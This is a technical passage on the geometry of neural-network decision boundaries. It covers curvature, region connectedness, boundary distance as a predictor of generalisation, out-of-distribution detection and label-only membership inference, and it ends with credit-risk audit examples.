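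The boundary might still be much further away between these directions. If it were a 50-dimensional box with every face 1 away, it would be 1 away along each axis, about 2.9 away in a typical random direction, and 7.1 away at a corner. If it were a sphere of radius 1, it would be 1 away in every direction. Paiton and colleagues measured the distance along 100 random directions in each subspace formed by combining the directions found so far. The distance usually changed smoothly between the axes and grew slowly as they added directions, mostly over the first few. Less often, the boundary was much further away between two axes, and this was rarer after adversarial training.

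A distance of 0.2 therefore describes reasonably well how fragile the ordinary network's decision is, but the boundary is not much farther away in many other directions. A slightly different search, or a small change in how the auditor scales the features, could select one of those directions and highlight quite different pixels. An explanation based only on the nearest direction would make the decision seem to depend on one specific pattern. Reporting several perpendicular directions with their distances would show how arbitrary the first one is.

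The nearest rival class can be arbitrary too. Paiton and colleagues measured how evenly the other labels were spread over the 50 directions. Adversarial training made the spread more even for eight of the ten original classes with ResNet-50 and for six with WideResNet. They conclude that, after adversarial training, the nearby classes depend less on similarity of meaning.

The search is greedy, committing to each direction before looking for the next, so any distance it finds may be longer than the shortest one. This doesn't weaken the main finding, because every point it found has a different label, and a better search could only find closer ones. The averages over random directions are less reliable. Paiton and colleagues discarded boundary points outside the valid pixel range, which left as few as 40% of the directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the other. More distant points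 are more likely to fall outside the range, so discarding them probably made the reported averages too low.

The results also cover only 50 of 3,072 possible perpendicular directions. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 such directions for over 95% of images. In six-dimensional subspaces for the ordinary network, about 90% of random directions left the valid range before reaching the boundary. A loan application with 20 features has at most 20 perpendicular directions, and these experiments do not show how many of them would lead to a nearby boundary.

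### How the boundary bends

At a boundary point, the plane that contains the normal and one direction along the boundary cuts the boundary in a curve. The curvature of this curve measures how much the boundary bends in that direction, and it equals one divided by the radius of the circle that fits the curve best at that point. A flat boundary has a curvature of zero. With n features, n − 1 directions along the boundary, all perpendicular to each other, capture its most extreme bending, and the curvatures in these directions are the principal curvatures.

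The ellipse x²/4 + y² = 1 has one principal curvature at each point. At (2, 0) the curvature is 2, so the best-fitting circle has a radius of 0.5. At (0, 1) it is 0.25, so the radius is 4. For a score F and a unit vector v tangent to the boundary, the size of the curvature along v is |vᵀHv| divided by the length of F's gradient, where H is F's matrix of second derivatives. With F = x²/4 + y², vᵀHv is 2 at (2, 0) and the gradient has length 1, so the formula also gives a curvature of 2.

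Curvature determines how quickly the boundary direction turns as the input moves. Suppose an input is a distance d from a boundary that bends around it with radius R. A small sideways move s turns the direction by about s/(R − d) radians, which is about 7 degrees when d = 0.2, R = 1 and s = 0.1. If the boundary bends away from the input instead, the denominator is R + d and the turn is about 5 degrees. If the boundary is flat, the direction doesn't turn. When R equals d, the input is on the medial axis.

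Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made the first large measurements in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), computing principal curvatures at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On both small networks they tested, most curvatures were close to zero and a few were large. This fits the later finding of 50 short directions, less than 2% of the total.

Different images also shared some of the strongly curved directions. Fawzi and colleagues found 200 of these directions using 100 training images, and one network's boundary was also unusually curved along the leading ones near images they had not used. The part of the shortest label-changing perturbations that lay in these 200 directions had 60% to 64% of their total length, compared with 25% for random noise and about 10% for the difference between two images. A boundary direction can therefore reveal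 a weakness that the network has on many inputs, so an auditor should check whether other inputs have similar directions before presenting it as the explanation of one decision.

To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues replaced the networks' ReLUs with smooth units, because a ReLU network's boundary bends only where its flat pieces meet. They used 50 images, with ten boundary points for each according to an appendix, although the main text mentions 50 points. The boundary was more curved at these points than between pairs of test images, and more curved within the subspaces of short directions than within random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places, especially close to the images, which should make the boundary direction more stable.

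Both papers report that boundaries near images tend to have negative curvature, but the term may refer to opposite shapes. In the formula that Fawzi and colleagues print, a boundary that encloses the input has negative curvature. Paiton and colleagues say that curvature at the nearest boundary point can be positive only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to the boundary. That restriction applies to boundaries that bend around the input, so their negative curvature, read literally, describes boundaries that bend away from it.

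Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier curvature formulas are wrong, and test them on spheres, where every principal curvature should be one over the radius. For a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, the correct value is 0.1, and a formula from 2016 has an average error of 0.01. The error would be exactly this if the formula got nine values right and added a tenth, equal to zero, for the direction perpendicular to the surface. An extra zero among 3,072 values would hardly matter. A version from Moosavi-Dezfooli's thesis has much larger errors, apparently because it doesn't scale the gradient to length one. Fawzi and colleagues print the same unscaled expression, so their curvatures are reliable only if their software did the scaling. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier results may have been correct for the cases studied.

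### How training moves the boundary

Mickisch and colleagues tracked the distance from 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images to the decision boundary while a network learned to classify clothing. The average distance, which was about the same for both sets, jumped after the first pass through the training data, then fell over the rest of the 40 passes. When they replaced half of each training batch with adversarial images, the distance stayed much higher and fell only slightly. With the same change on MNIST, the distance rose slightly and ended nearly twice as high as with ordinary training.

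These distances come from applying DeepFool to probabilities. As shown earlier, this method can greatly overestimate the distance when the network is confident. Confidence usually grows during training, so this error alone would have made the distances rise, and the fall in distance is probably real. However, Mickisch and colleagues show it only for small networks on two simple datasets and leave their CIFAR-10 results to a later version.

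They found evidence against two explanations for the fall in distance. Overfitting should have raised the test error, but the distance fell while the test error was still improving. The networks were also large enough to keep the boundary away from the images, since the same designs did so with adversarial training. They suggest instead that training pulls the boundary towards misclassified images. Once the boundary passes an image, that image is classified correctly but is still very close to the boundary. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also saw a general fall in distance among correctly classified images.

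A measured distance therefore applies only to the version of the model that was audited. If the owner trains the model further, the boundary may move closer to many inputs while accuracy barely changes.

Distances to the boundary seem to change less when a network is retrained from scratch than the changes in directions or regions might suggest. Paiton and colleagues trained their MNIST networks from five random starting points and found that the distances for one image varied less across networks than distances varied across images on one network. They trained only one copy of each CIFAR-10 network.

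Two networks can have similar distances to their boundaries even if the boundaries are in different places. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) compared pictures of networks' decision regions. Training the same architecture repeatedly gave very similar pictures, whereas changing the architecture visibly changed the boundaries. Agreement between training runs depended strongly on width, the number of units per layer. Very narrow and very wide networks reproduced their boundaries well and had relatively few regions.

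This is compatible with the conclusion of Paiton and colleagues that the training method matters much more than the architecture, because they compared average distances and curvatures, which can be equal for two networks that disagree about many inputs. They also compared only two architectures, both ResNets. An auditor can expect the typical distance to depend mainly on the training method, but should not assume that a particular applicant's nearest boundary point carries over to a model with another architecture.

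### Whether each label has a single region

A decision region could be one connected piece or many separate pockets. Fawzi and colleagues tested this on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, by looking for a path that stays within the region between two images with the same label. They first tried a straight line. If the line left the region, they moved its midpoint to the nearest point they could find with the right label, then repeated this on each half.

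The method found a path for all 1,000 pairs of real images. It also found paths for 1,000 pairs in which one image was a photograph of something else, altered to get the label, and for 1,000 in which one was altered random noise. If isolated pockets had held even 1% of each class's images, about 20 of the 1,000 real pairs would have had one image in a pocket and one outside it, with no path between them. Much smaller pockets could have gone unnoticed. The method also checks only a sample of points along each path, so it could miss a thin gap.

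Straight lines stayed inside the region for about 80% of pairs. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary got a similar result for the network that distinguishes ships from planes, where 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified test ships stayed in the ship region. Even the ship with the fewest such lines had 220, and chains of them connected every pair of ships. They conclude that the region is star-shaped, but their figures don't show that it contains a point from which the straight line to every other point in the region stays inside, as a star-shaped region must.

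These regions are connected but not convex. Fawzi and colleagues found that a random weighted average of five or more images from the same region usually falls outside it. An auditor who uses the "average approved applicant" to describe a model should therefore check that the model would approve that applicant. An auditor also can't assume that every point between two inputs with the same label has that label too.

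Connectedness can also follow from the network's design. With one feature and one unit per hidden layer, a ReLU network's score either never falls or never rises as the feature increases, so the label changes at most once. The network can't give one label to values between 20 and 80 and the other to values below 20 or above 80. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves a general version for almost all networks whose hidden layers are narrower than the input and don't widen from one layer to the next. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) points out that results of this kind show limits on what narrow networks can represent. If the right decisions form separate regions, such a network has to get some of them wrong.

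The regions are also very large. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) estimates their dimension by cutting the input space with random flat slices. In three dimensions, a random line almost always misses a curve but often hits a solid object, so the lowest-dimensional slice that reliably meets a region indicates the region's dimension. For a CIFAR-10 network, low-dimensional slices were enough to find inputs assigned to a chosen class with probability above one half. Each region therefore has close to the full 3,072 dimensions, and a second training run gave consistent results. Real images of a class take up far fewer dimensions, so most inputs that the network confidently classifies as ships don't look like ships.

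### How much boundary there is

In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko estimate the total size of the boundary, rather than distances from individual inputs, by counting random points close to it. Suppose a boundary of unknown length crosses a square of area 1, and 2% of random points lie within 0.01 of it. Those points lie in a strip 0.02 wide with an area of about 0.02, and dividing the area by the width gives a length of about 1. In more dimensions, the strip becomes a layer around a surface, and the same division gives the surface's size, which they call its volume. The count's accuracy depends on the number of points sampled, not the number of features, so the method is practical for images.

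Deciding whether a point is close to the boundary requires a search. Burfitt and colleagues change every pixel by a small fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, and check whether the label changes. This single step can miss a nearby boundary, so their count of points close to the boundary tends to be too low.

The step also measures distance in the maximum norm, whereas the theory uses Euclidean distance. They argue that the two distances differ by a nearly constant factor when there are many features. For a randomly oriented flat boundary and 3,072 features, this factor is about 44. The factor is smaller if a few pixels dominate the gradient, so comparisons between networks with very different gradients are less reliable.

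The method fails far from the training data, where the vanishing gradients described earlier became more common in networks trained past the point of best test performance. It counts a point without a usable gradient as far from the boundary, even if the point is close. Burfitt and colleagues therefore concentrated on two other areas, one around the training images and one around boundary points on the lines between images of different classes. An auditor measuring an unusual applicant's distance to the boundary faces the same problem, because a failed gradient search is least reliable as evidence of a large distance where real data are scarce.

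They trained ten networks at each of six rates of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. For convolutional networks, the boundary around the training images was generally smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The boundary between classes usually grew with dropout, even while accuracy was improving. Fully connected networks gave mixed results, and on MNIST the boundary between classes shrank or grew with dropout depending on the training algorithm. The abstract's claim that boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy for convolutional networks is stronger than these results support.

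### What a two-dimensional picture hides

People can't see a boundary in 3,072 dimensions, so researchers often draw the part that lies in a two-dimensional slice. The simplest way is to query a grid of points and colour each by its label, but this misses anything narrower than the grid spacing. Tools such as *SplineCam* (2023) are meant to draw the boundary exactly.

A ReLU network's boundary can be drawn exactly in a slice because the scores are linear wherever the same units are on, a fact the exact distance methods also use. The first layer's units switch along straight lines, which cut the slice into polygons. Each later layer's units can cut these into smaller polygons. Any boundary inside a final polygon is a straight segment. For the earlier score 3 − 4·max(0, x₁) − 3·max(0, x₂), the polygons are the four quadrants. The boundary is the line x₂ = 1 in the upper left, a segment from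 (0, 1) to (0.75, 0) in the upper right, and the line x₁ = 0.75 in the lower right.

*Expressivity Saturation* (2026) used exact enumeration to track small networks with two features during training. On two interlocking crescents of points, the boundary gradually took on the shape of the data. When the labels of 10,000 points were random, the network formed no effective boundary, and the number of polygons fell. A two-dimensional picture can show the whole boundary only when there are two features, and with more features it omits almost all of it.

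A slice shows distances correctly, but the nearest boundary point usually lies outside it. Suppose a flat boundary is 0.2 from a CIFAR-10 image. A slice through the image in two random directions is nearly parallel to the boundary, and the nearest boundary point in it is typically about 8 away. If the slice instead contains the direction to the nearest boundary point, the distance in the picture is 0.2. The first slice makes the decision look about forty times as robust as the second. Paiton and colleagues chose slices that contain both a direction in which the boundary is close and the furthest boundary point they had sampled.

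Another common choice is the plane through three real images. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) uses planes through three images of the same class and counts the separate regions in each plane. This count can't show that a region is disconnected in the full space, because a connected region can appear as several pieces in a plane, just as a slice across both arms of a horseshoe shows two pieces.

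Slices through images of random pixels are less useful. A lemma in the supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* shows that if a network's output can't change too quickly, nearly all such images get about the same output, so a slice through them would show little. The outputs of ordinary networks change so quickly near real images that the lemma guarantees nothing useful for them, but it does suggest why researchers prefer slices through real images.

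### Language models that classify from examples

A language model can act as a classifier if its prompt contains labelled examples followed by a new input. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) plotted the resulting decision boundaries in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. Each example was a pair of numbers with one of two labels, and the model labelled every point on a 50 × 50 grid, which took 2,500 queries per plot. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters.

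The language models produced ragged boundaries with scattered patches of the wrong label, even when a straight line separated the two classes and the prompt contained 128 examples. Standard classifiers produced smooth boundaries from fewer examples. Adding examples made the language models more accurate but left the regions fragmented, and larger models were more accurate but had no smoother boundaries. A model can therefore score well on a test and still have many inputs whose label flips after a tiny change.

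Shuffling the same 32 examples or renaming the labels also changed the boundary, even though neither changes the input. Storing one model's weights in 4 bits instead of 8 changed the predicted labels mainly where the two probabilities were close to one half. Before measuring a distance, an auditor has to fix the numerical precision and the exact prompt, including the order of the examples. Repeating the measurement with the examples shuffled would show how much of the result comes from the prompt.

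Some of the raggedness may arise because the models receive numbers as text, so 29.9 and 30.0 can be represented very differently even though the values are close. The results of Zhao and colleagues' attempts to smooth the boundaries are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Further training on 1,000 artificial classification tasks helped when it adjusted the layers that take in and process the input, but much less when it adjusted only the final layer. Training one model on the 128 examples themselves didn't help.

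For the two closed models, the label was the generated word, so any randomness in generation would also appear as scattered patches. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have smoother boundaries. An auditor can repeat the test on a current model with label-only access, but only for tasks with very few features, because a grid with 50 values per feature needs 125,000 queries for just three features.

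## What distance to the boundary predicts

Researchers have used boundary distance to predict how accurate a model will be on new data, whether an input is unlike the training data, whether a prediction is wrong, and whether an example was in the training set. All four uses rest mainly on correlations, and those correlations depend on which models the researchers compared and how they estimated the distances.

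### Accuracy on new data

A network's generalisation gap is its accuracy on the training data minus its accuracy on new data. In 2018, Jiang and colleagues tried to predict this gap from the training data alone. They trained 756 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying the width, weight penalty and other settings. For each network, they estimated to first order the distance from correctly classified training images to the boundary, at the input and at three hidden layers. They summarised the distances at each of these four places by five numbers, including the median and quartiles, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the gap from the logarithms of the 20 numbers.

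On networks not used to fit it, the formula explained 90% of the variation in the gap for ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, 81% for residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 96% for residual networks on CIFAR-100. The best single layer explained 84%, 33% and 94%, respectively.

This test was probably easier than it looks. Jiang and colleagues trained every configuration two or three times, so unless they kept copies of the same configuration together when splitting the networks, nearly every held-out network closely matched one used to fit the formula. Some networks also had 20% of their training labels corrupted or very strong weight penalties, which affect the gap directly and may affect the distances too. An auditor would need many similar networks with known gaps before using such a formula on a new one.

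Distances at the input were less promising. In one comparison of two networks, with 55% and 85% test accuracy, the more accurate network had larger hidden-layer distances but slightly smaller input distances.

### Directions in which the data vary

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2024), in *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too*, tested whether networks with larger average distances to the decision boundary are more accurate on new data. They used 550 image classifiers from a 2020 competition, divided into eight sets. The networks in each set were trained on the same dataset to almost zero loss, but they differ in training settings and test accuracy. For each set, Mouton and colleagues ranked the networks by average distance over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. They compared this ranking with the networks' ranking by test accuracy using Kendall's rank correlation, which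 is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if opposite, and about 0 if unrelated.

| Distance | Average correlation | Worst set | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, any direction | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.68 |
| First hidden layer | 0.51 | −0.07 | 0.80 |
| Average of all hidden layers | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Input, restricted directions | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.87 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.24 means the network with the larger distance is more accurate in 62% of pairs, compared with 83% for a correlation of 0.66.

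The restriction comes from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the training data vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. Mouton and colleagues kept only the first three to eight of these directions, depending on the dataset, and looked for the nearest boundary point that they could reach by combining them. If the rows of a matrix P are these directions, each of length one, the first-order estimate becomes

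(fᵢ − fⱼ) / ‖P(∇fᵢ − ∇fⱼ)‖,

where fᵢ is the predicted class's score and fⱼ is a rival's. Multiplying by P removes every part of the gradient that lies outside the chosen directions. Mouton and colleagues repeat this step as DeepFool does, moving a quarter of the estimated distance each time and keeping every feature within the range found in the data.

For the linear score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and the input (3, 4), the unrestricted distance is 4. If the two features rise and fall together in the data, so that the main direction is (1, 1)/√2, the restricted distance is 20/(7/√2), or about 4.04. If one feature usually rises as the other falls, the main direction is (1, −1)/√2 and the restricted distance is 20/(1/√2), or about 28.3. The boundary is the same in both cases, but in the second the data hardly vary in the direction of the shortest path to it.

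Mouton and colleagues explain the poor results for unrestricted distance in a similar way. The border pixels of MNIST digits are zero in every training image, so we learn little about how the network will classify new digits from a boundary point that changes those pixels. They also measured distances within groups of ten consecutive principal components on two of the sets. The correlation with accuracy fell as they moved to components with less variation, and eventually became negative.

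The two measures aren't perfectly comparable, because the unrestricted distances come from a single first-order step and the restricted ones from a repeated search. Mouton and colleagues chose the single step because it predicted accuracy better, so a more careful distance estimate made the unrestricted measure a worse predictor. They chose the method's settings using four of the sets and, reassuringly, still got good results on the other four.

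With the restricted measure, shallow and deep networks often followed separate trends, so networks with the same average distance could have different accuracies. The measure would also fail on data whose classes differ mainly in a direction with little variation. Mouton's dissertation, which extends this work, covers only small images and fairly small networks.

The distance to the boundary in a restricted set of directions is always at least as large as the unrestricted distance, so a large restricted distance doesn't show that a decision is robust to arbitrary errors in the data. The restricted distance is useful for comparing models, but the unrestricted distance is still the right measure of how small a change could reverse a decision.

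### Average distance and model size

Von Berg and colleagues define a classifier's class stability S as its average boundary distance over the data distribution. Their main theorem relates S to the size of the model. Consider a finite family of two-label classifiers, and let p be the logarithm of the number of classifiers in it, which plays the role of the number of parameters. Let n be the number of training examples and d the number of features, with p at least n. Suppose the lowest true error rate in the family is R, and some classifier's training error is below R by at least ε, so that it has partly memorised noise. If n is large enough, then with high probability every such classifier satisfies

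S < max{ (3K/ε)·√(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d)·log(6K/ε)) },

where K is a fixed constant and c describes how widely the data are spread.

When the first term is larger, doubling the bound on S requires four times as many parameters. To keep the bound from shrinking as features are added, p must be on the order of nd, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The value of K is unspecified, so this is only a rough scale, and a model of that size isn't guaranteed to be stable.

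The proof replaces the classifier's label, which jumps from −1 to 1 at the boundary, with a ramp that rises steadily from −1 at a distance of S/2 on one side to 1 at the same distance on the other. A larger S makes the ramp flatter. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, meaning that any slowly changing function has nearly the same value at almost all inputs. A flat ramp therefore can't match random labels well, and few inputs lie close enough to the boundary for the ramp and the classifier's label to differ.

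The same assumption limits S directly, because the signed distance is a slowly changing function. If the data are Gaussian with 3,072 features and a typical length of 1, the average distance to any boundary that splits them evenly is at most about 0.014, however many parameters the model has. Under this assumption, S can be much larger only if nearly all inputs get the same label. Data in separate clusters avoid this limit, and von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to such mixtures.

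Von Berg and colleagues trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until training accuracy reached at least 99%. They estimated each test image's distance with several attacks, including DeepFool, and recorded 2.0 if none succeeded within that distance. On CIFAR-10, average distance and test accuracy both increased with width, whereas the size of the weights didn't track accuracy in the same way. The attacks failed mostly on the largest networks, so the cap at 2.0 may have hidden some of the increase. Attacks give only upper bounds on distance, so the averages aren't guaranteed to be lower bounds, though Von Berg and colleagues call them conservative lower bounds.

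Training time confounded the relationship between network width and distance to the boundary. Among MNIST networks with eight hidden layers, the average distance at first fell as width increased. However, the narrowest networks had needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest had needed only two. Longer training can increase distances even after the predicted labels are correct. When every network was trained for seven passes, the average distance increased with width across the whole range.

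These results are compatible with the weak correlation for unrestricted distances in the competition networks. Von Berg and colleagues changed mainly the width, while the competition networks differed in several settings at once. Distance can rise with accuracy as a network gets wider and still predict poorly which of two differently trained networks is more accurate.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

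A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will assign one of its ten labels to a picture of anything else. In *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, Liu and Qin (2024) try to detect such pictures by their distance to the decision boundary in the last hidden layer.

Only a linear step remains after this layer. If z is the list of numbers that the layer outputs, the logit of class c is w_c·z + b_c, where w_c and b_c are the class's weights and constant. Let i be the predicted class. Classes i and c tie where

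(wᵢ − w_c)·z + (bᵢ − b_c) = 0,

which is a flat boundary, or hyperplane. The predicted class's lead over c is a linear score with weights wᵢ − w_c, so the distance to the hyperplane is

(logit of i − logit of c) / ‖wᵢ − w_c‖.

z has to cross this hyperplane to get label c, so the formula gives a lower bound on the distance to c's decision region. The region is further away if a third class scores higher than c just past the hyperplane, as may happen. The bound is exact for the nearest hyperplane.

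The network already computes the logits that give the numerators, and the denominators are fixed for each pair of classes. In a test by Liu and Qin, classifying an image took 0.53 milliseconds with or without computing the distances this way, while finding them by repeated search took 992 milliseconds.

Their detector averages the distances to all the rival classes, divides by the distance from z to the average training image in the same layer, and marks the input as unfamiliar if the result is low. The division helps because all the distances tend to grow as z moves away from that average. For example, if every b_c is zero, doubling z doubles every distance without changing the label.

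For each classifier, the table averages results over four collections of unfamiliar images. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 missed | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 90.1% | 60.8% | 82.0% | 67.0% |
| Energy, a score based on all the logits | 91.8% | 44.9% | 86.2% | 58.4% |
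| Distance to similar training images | 94.2% | 33.7% | 85.0% | 54.0% |
| Liu and Qin's detector | 94.2% | 31.1% | 89.3% | 51.2% |

Liu and Qin's detector improves greatly on softmax probability, but it still misses half of the unfamiliar images for ImageNet. It also isn't the best method on every collection. On images of textures, for example, its AUROC for ImageNet was 92.1%, compared with 97.1% for comparison with similar training images.

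Boundary distance explains only part of the result. Without the division, the average distance had an AUROC of 86.5% on ImageNet, barely above the energy score. Keeping the division but using only the nearest boundary also worked less well than averaging over all the rival classes. The best detector therefore uses an input's position relative to every class and to the training data as a whole.

### What a hidden layer leaves out

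The distance in the last hidden layer doesn't measure how much the image would have to change. If the earlier layers have a Lipschitz constant of L, a hidden distance of h guarantees an input distance of at least h/L. L can be very large for an ordinary network, so this lower bound may be too small to be useful. A short hidden distance also doesn't prove that the image is close to the boundary, because the image may have to change a lot to produce even a small hidden change in the required direction.

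There may be no image that produces the nearest tie the formula finds. If the last hidden layer uses ReLU, for example, its outputs z can't be negative. Suppose the difference between two logits is 3z₁ + 4z₂ − 5 and an input gives z = (4, 0.5). The formula puts the nearest tie at (2.92, −0.94), 1.8 away, but the layer can't output a negative z₂. The nearest tie without negative values is at about (1.67, 0), roughly 2.39 away, and the layer may be unable to output that either.

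This matters little for a detector, which only has to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. But an auditor needs a distance measured at the input to tell an applicant what to change, or to show that small errors in a record can't reverse a decision.

### Errors and confidence

If a boundary is in the right place, a model should make more errors close to it. Suppose the chance that an applicant repays a loan rises evenly from 0% at an income of 0 to 100% at an income of 100. The most accurate rule approves incomes above 50. It misjudges 40% of applicants at 60 and 10% at 90, so a short distance is a useful warning of error.

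If the lender's boundary is at 70 instead, applicants at 55 and 85 are both 15 away from it. The model refuses the first group, 55% of whom would have repaid, and approves the second, 15% of whom will default. Distance can't measure this difference in error rates, which depends on where the boundary should be.

Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, compared several properties of correctly and incorrectly classified images, including confidence, gradients and boundary distance. They conclude that these properties differ considerably only between these two groups, not between training images and new ones. Their search for the boundary may have produced part of the difference in distance. As printed in the paper, the search takes steps that make the true label less likely until the predicted label changes. These steps tend to move a correctly classified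 image towards the boundary, but they can move a misclassified one deeper into the wrong region, which makes the measured distance too long.

For a linear classifier with two labels, distance to the boundary gives no information beyond the probability of the predicted label. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* points out that the two put inputs in the same order. In a neural network, two inputs with the same probability can be at different distances, so distance could in principle reveal an error that the probability does not.

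An auditor could test this by predicting errors on new data from the probability alone, then from the probability and the distance together, and comparing the results. Rezaei and Liu designed their experiments to detect membership in the training set, and Liu and Qin compared distance with softmax probability for unfamiliar images. Neither result is a good reason to treat a short distance as a better sign of error than a low probability.

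### Membership in the training set

Membership inference means working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. This can reveal private information. For example, if a model was trained only on cancer patients, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person had cancer.

In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo and colleagues predict that an example was in the training set if its boundary distance exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold using a similar model that they train themselves, and set the distance to zero for misclassified examples. The simplest baseline treats every correctly classified example as a member. Its accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members is one half plus half the generalisation gap.

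For a CIFAR-100 network with 30,000 training images, the baseline was right 83.5% of the time, a test based on the network's probabilities 88.1%, and the distance test 88.0%. For an MNIST network with 1,000 training images, the same three tests were right 53.2%, 55.7% and 57.8% of the time, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the distance test matched one that used gradients with about 2,500 label queries per image. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, also found that training examples lie farther from the boundary than other examples.

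Hiding or altering a model's probabilities therefore doesn't protect its training data. MemGuard, a defence that alters the probabilities but keeps every label, reduced the probability test's accuracy on MNIST to 50%, no better than guessing, but left the distance test's accuracy at 57.8%. Only very strong weight penalties and differentially private training, which limits the influence of each training example, consistently reduced the leak, and both lowered the model's accuracy.

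The distance test's 88% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is less impressive than it sounds, because most of its success at recognizing non-members came from the network's errors. If the network classified all its training images correctly, we can infer from the baseline accuracy that it misclassified 67% of new ones. Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that their tests identified nearly all members, so the distance test must have wrongly flagged about 24% of non-members. It therefore recognized only about a quarter of the new images that the network classified correctly as non-members.

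Rezaei and Liu make the same criticism of earlier tests. A test based on probabilities was right 88% of the time on one CIFAR-100 network, even though it flagged 65% of non-members as members, because five-sixths of the images were members. On another CIFAR-100 network, only 21% of the flagged images were members when non-members outnumbered members five to one. Distance and other internal information sometimes helped slightly, but not enough for a reliable test, even when the attacker had full access to the model and knew the membership status of up to 80% of the images. Rezaei and Liu studied mainly images and caution that results may differ for data with few features. The clothing classifiers in the previous section also had about the same average distance for training and test images.

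Later work tried to reduce the false alarms. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that the usual HopSkipJump search missed the best distance for more than half of the examples, whereas first searching towards each rival class found it for almost all of them. It also compares each example's distance with those of neighbouring points. This makes sense because an easy image can be far from the boundary whether or not it was in the training set. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the combined method found more members at low false-alarm rates than earlier label-only tests did. However, *OSLO* (2024) describes existing label-only tests as needing many queries and having difficulty identifying many members without frequent false alarms.

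If a model has overfitted, distances measured from its training examples may make its decisions look more robust than they will be for new applicants. One group's decisions could also look more robust than another's only because more of its records were in the training set. Auditors should therefore measure distances on data the model has not seen.

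## Audits of individuals and groups by boundary distance

An auditor can use boundary points to examine a model's decision about one person, or collect them for many people and look for patterns in how the model treats a group. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary did both in 2020 with small neural networks that predict credit risk, credit-card default and income.

### One applicant at a time

To audit a decision about one person, the auditor first finds the closest flip point, using the constrained search described earlier with every feature free to change. The auditor then looks for constrained flip points, the nearest boundary points that can be reached by changing only chosen features. This involves searching along a line for a single numerical feature, or trying each value for a category such as housing status. Next, the auditor frees all the features that share a unit, such as those counted in months,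 and can then try any other combination. A plain-language explanation lists the changes that would reverse the decision and those that would not.

The first test used 10,459 credit records from a competition on explainable models run by the scoring company FICO. The network labelled 72.9% of test applicants correctly. It rated the first applicant a bad risk, and changing any one of the 20 features alone could not reverse that rating. Changing two features together could reverse it for 29 of the 190 possible pairs, and 13 of those pairs included the number of months since a lender last inquired about the applicant. An audit that varied one feature at a time would have missed all 29 pairs.

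The closest flip point differs noticeably from the applicant in five features:

| Feature | Applicant | Closest flip point | Closest flip point with whole-number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average months in file | 84 | 105.6 | 111.2 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 20 | 24.1 | 24 |
| Months since last delinquency | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Accounts opened in the last year | 1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Revolving credit in use (%) | 33 | 19.4 | 8.5 |

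Requiring whole-number counts affects the other features too, so credit use has to fall to 8.5% instead of 19.4%. The third row also looks wrong, because a more recent missed payment shouldn't help an applicant. An auditor could vary that feature alone at the flip point to check whether the change really helps.

The published explanation also contradicts itself. According to it, more than 20 satisfactory accounts and an average of more than 96 months in file are enough for a good rating. The supposedly smallest change already includes 24 accounts and 111.2 months, so its other three changes would be unnecessary. At least one of these entries must be wrong, and running the classifier on the applicant's data with only those two features changed would help show which.

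The second test used records of 30,000 credit-card customers, and the network classified 81.8% of test customers correctly. It predicted that the first customer, a 24-year-old woman with a current bill of $3,913, would default. If only this bill changed, it would have to fall to −$2,310,000 to reverse the prediction, meaning the card company would owe her over two million dollars. A payment of $24,750 two months earlier, more than six times her current bill, would also reverse it.

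Yousefzadeh and O'Leary argue that a customer with no bill can't default, and that the network never learned this because the training data contained no such examples. No real customer is anywhere near the figure of −$2,310,000, so the practical flaw is that the network still predicts "default" at a bill of zero, which a real customer can have. Test accuracy didn't reveal this because it measures only whether the predicted labels are correct on existing records, not how they change when the inputs change.

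The third test used the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The network classified 86.1% of test cases correctly. The first test case was a 25-year-old Black man with an 11th-grade education who worked 40 hours a week as a machine operator. The network gave a probability of 0.9989 that he earned $50,000 or less, and changing his recorded race shifted that probability by at most 0.0007.

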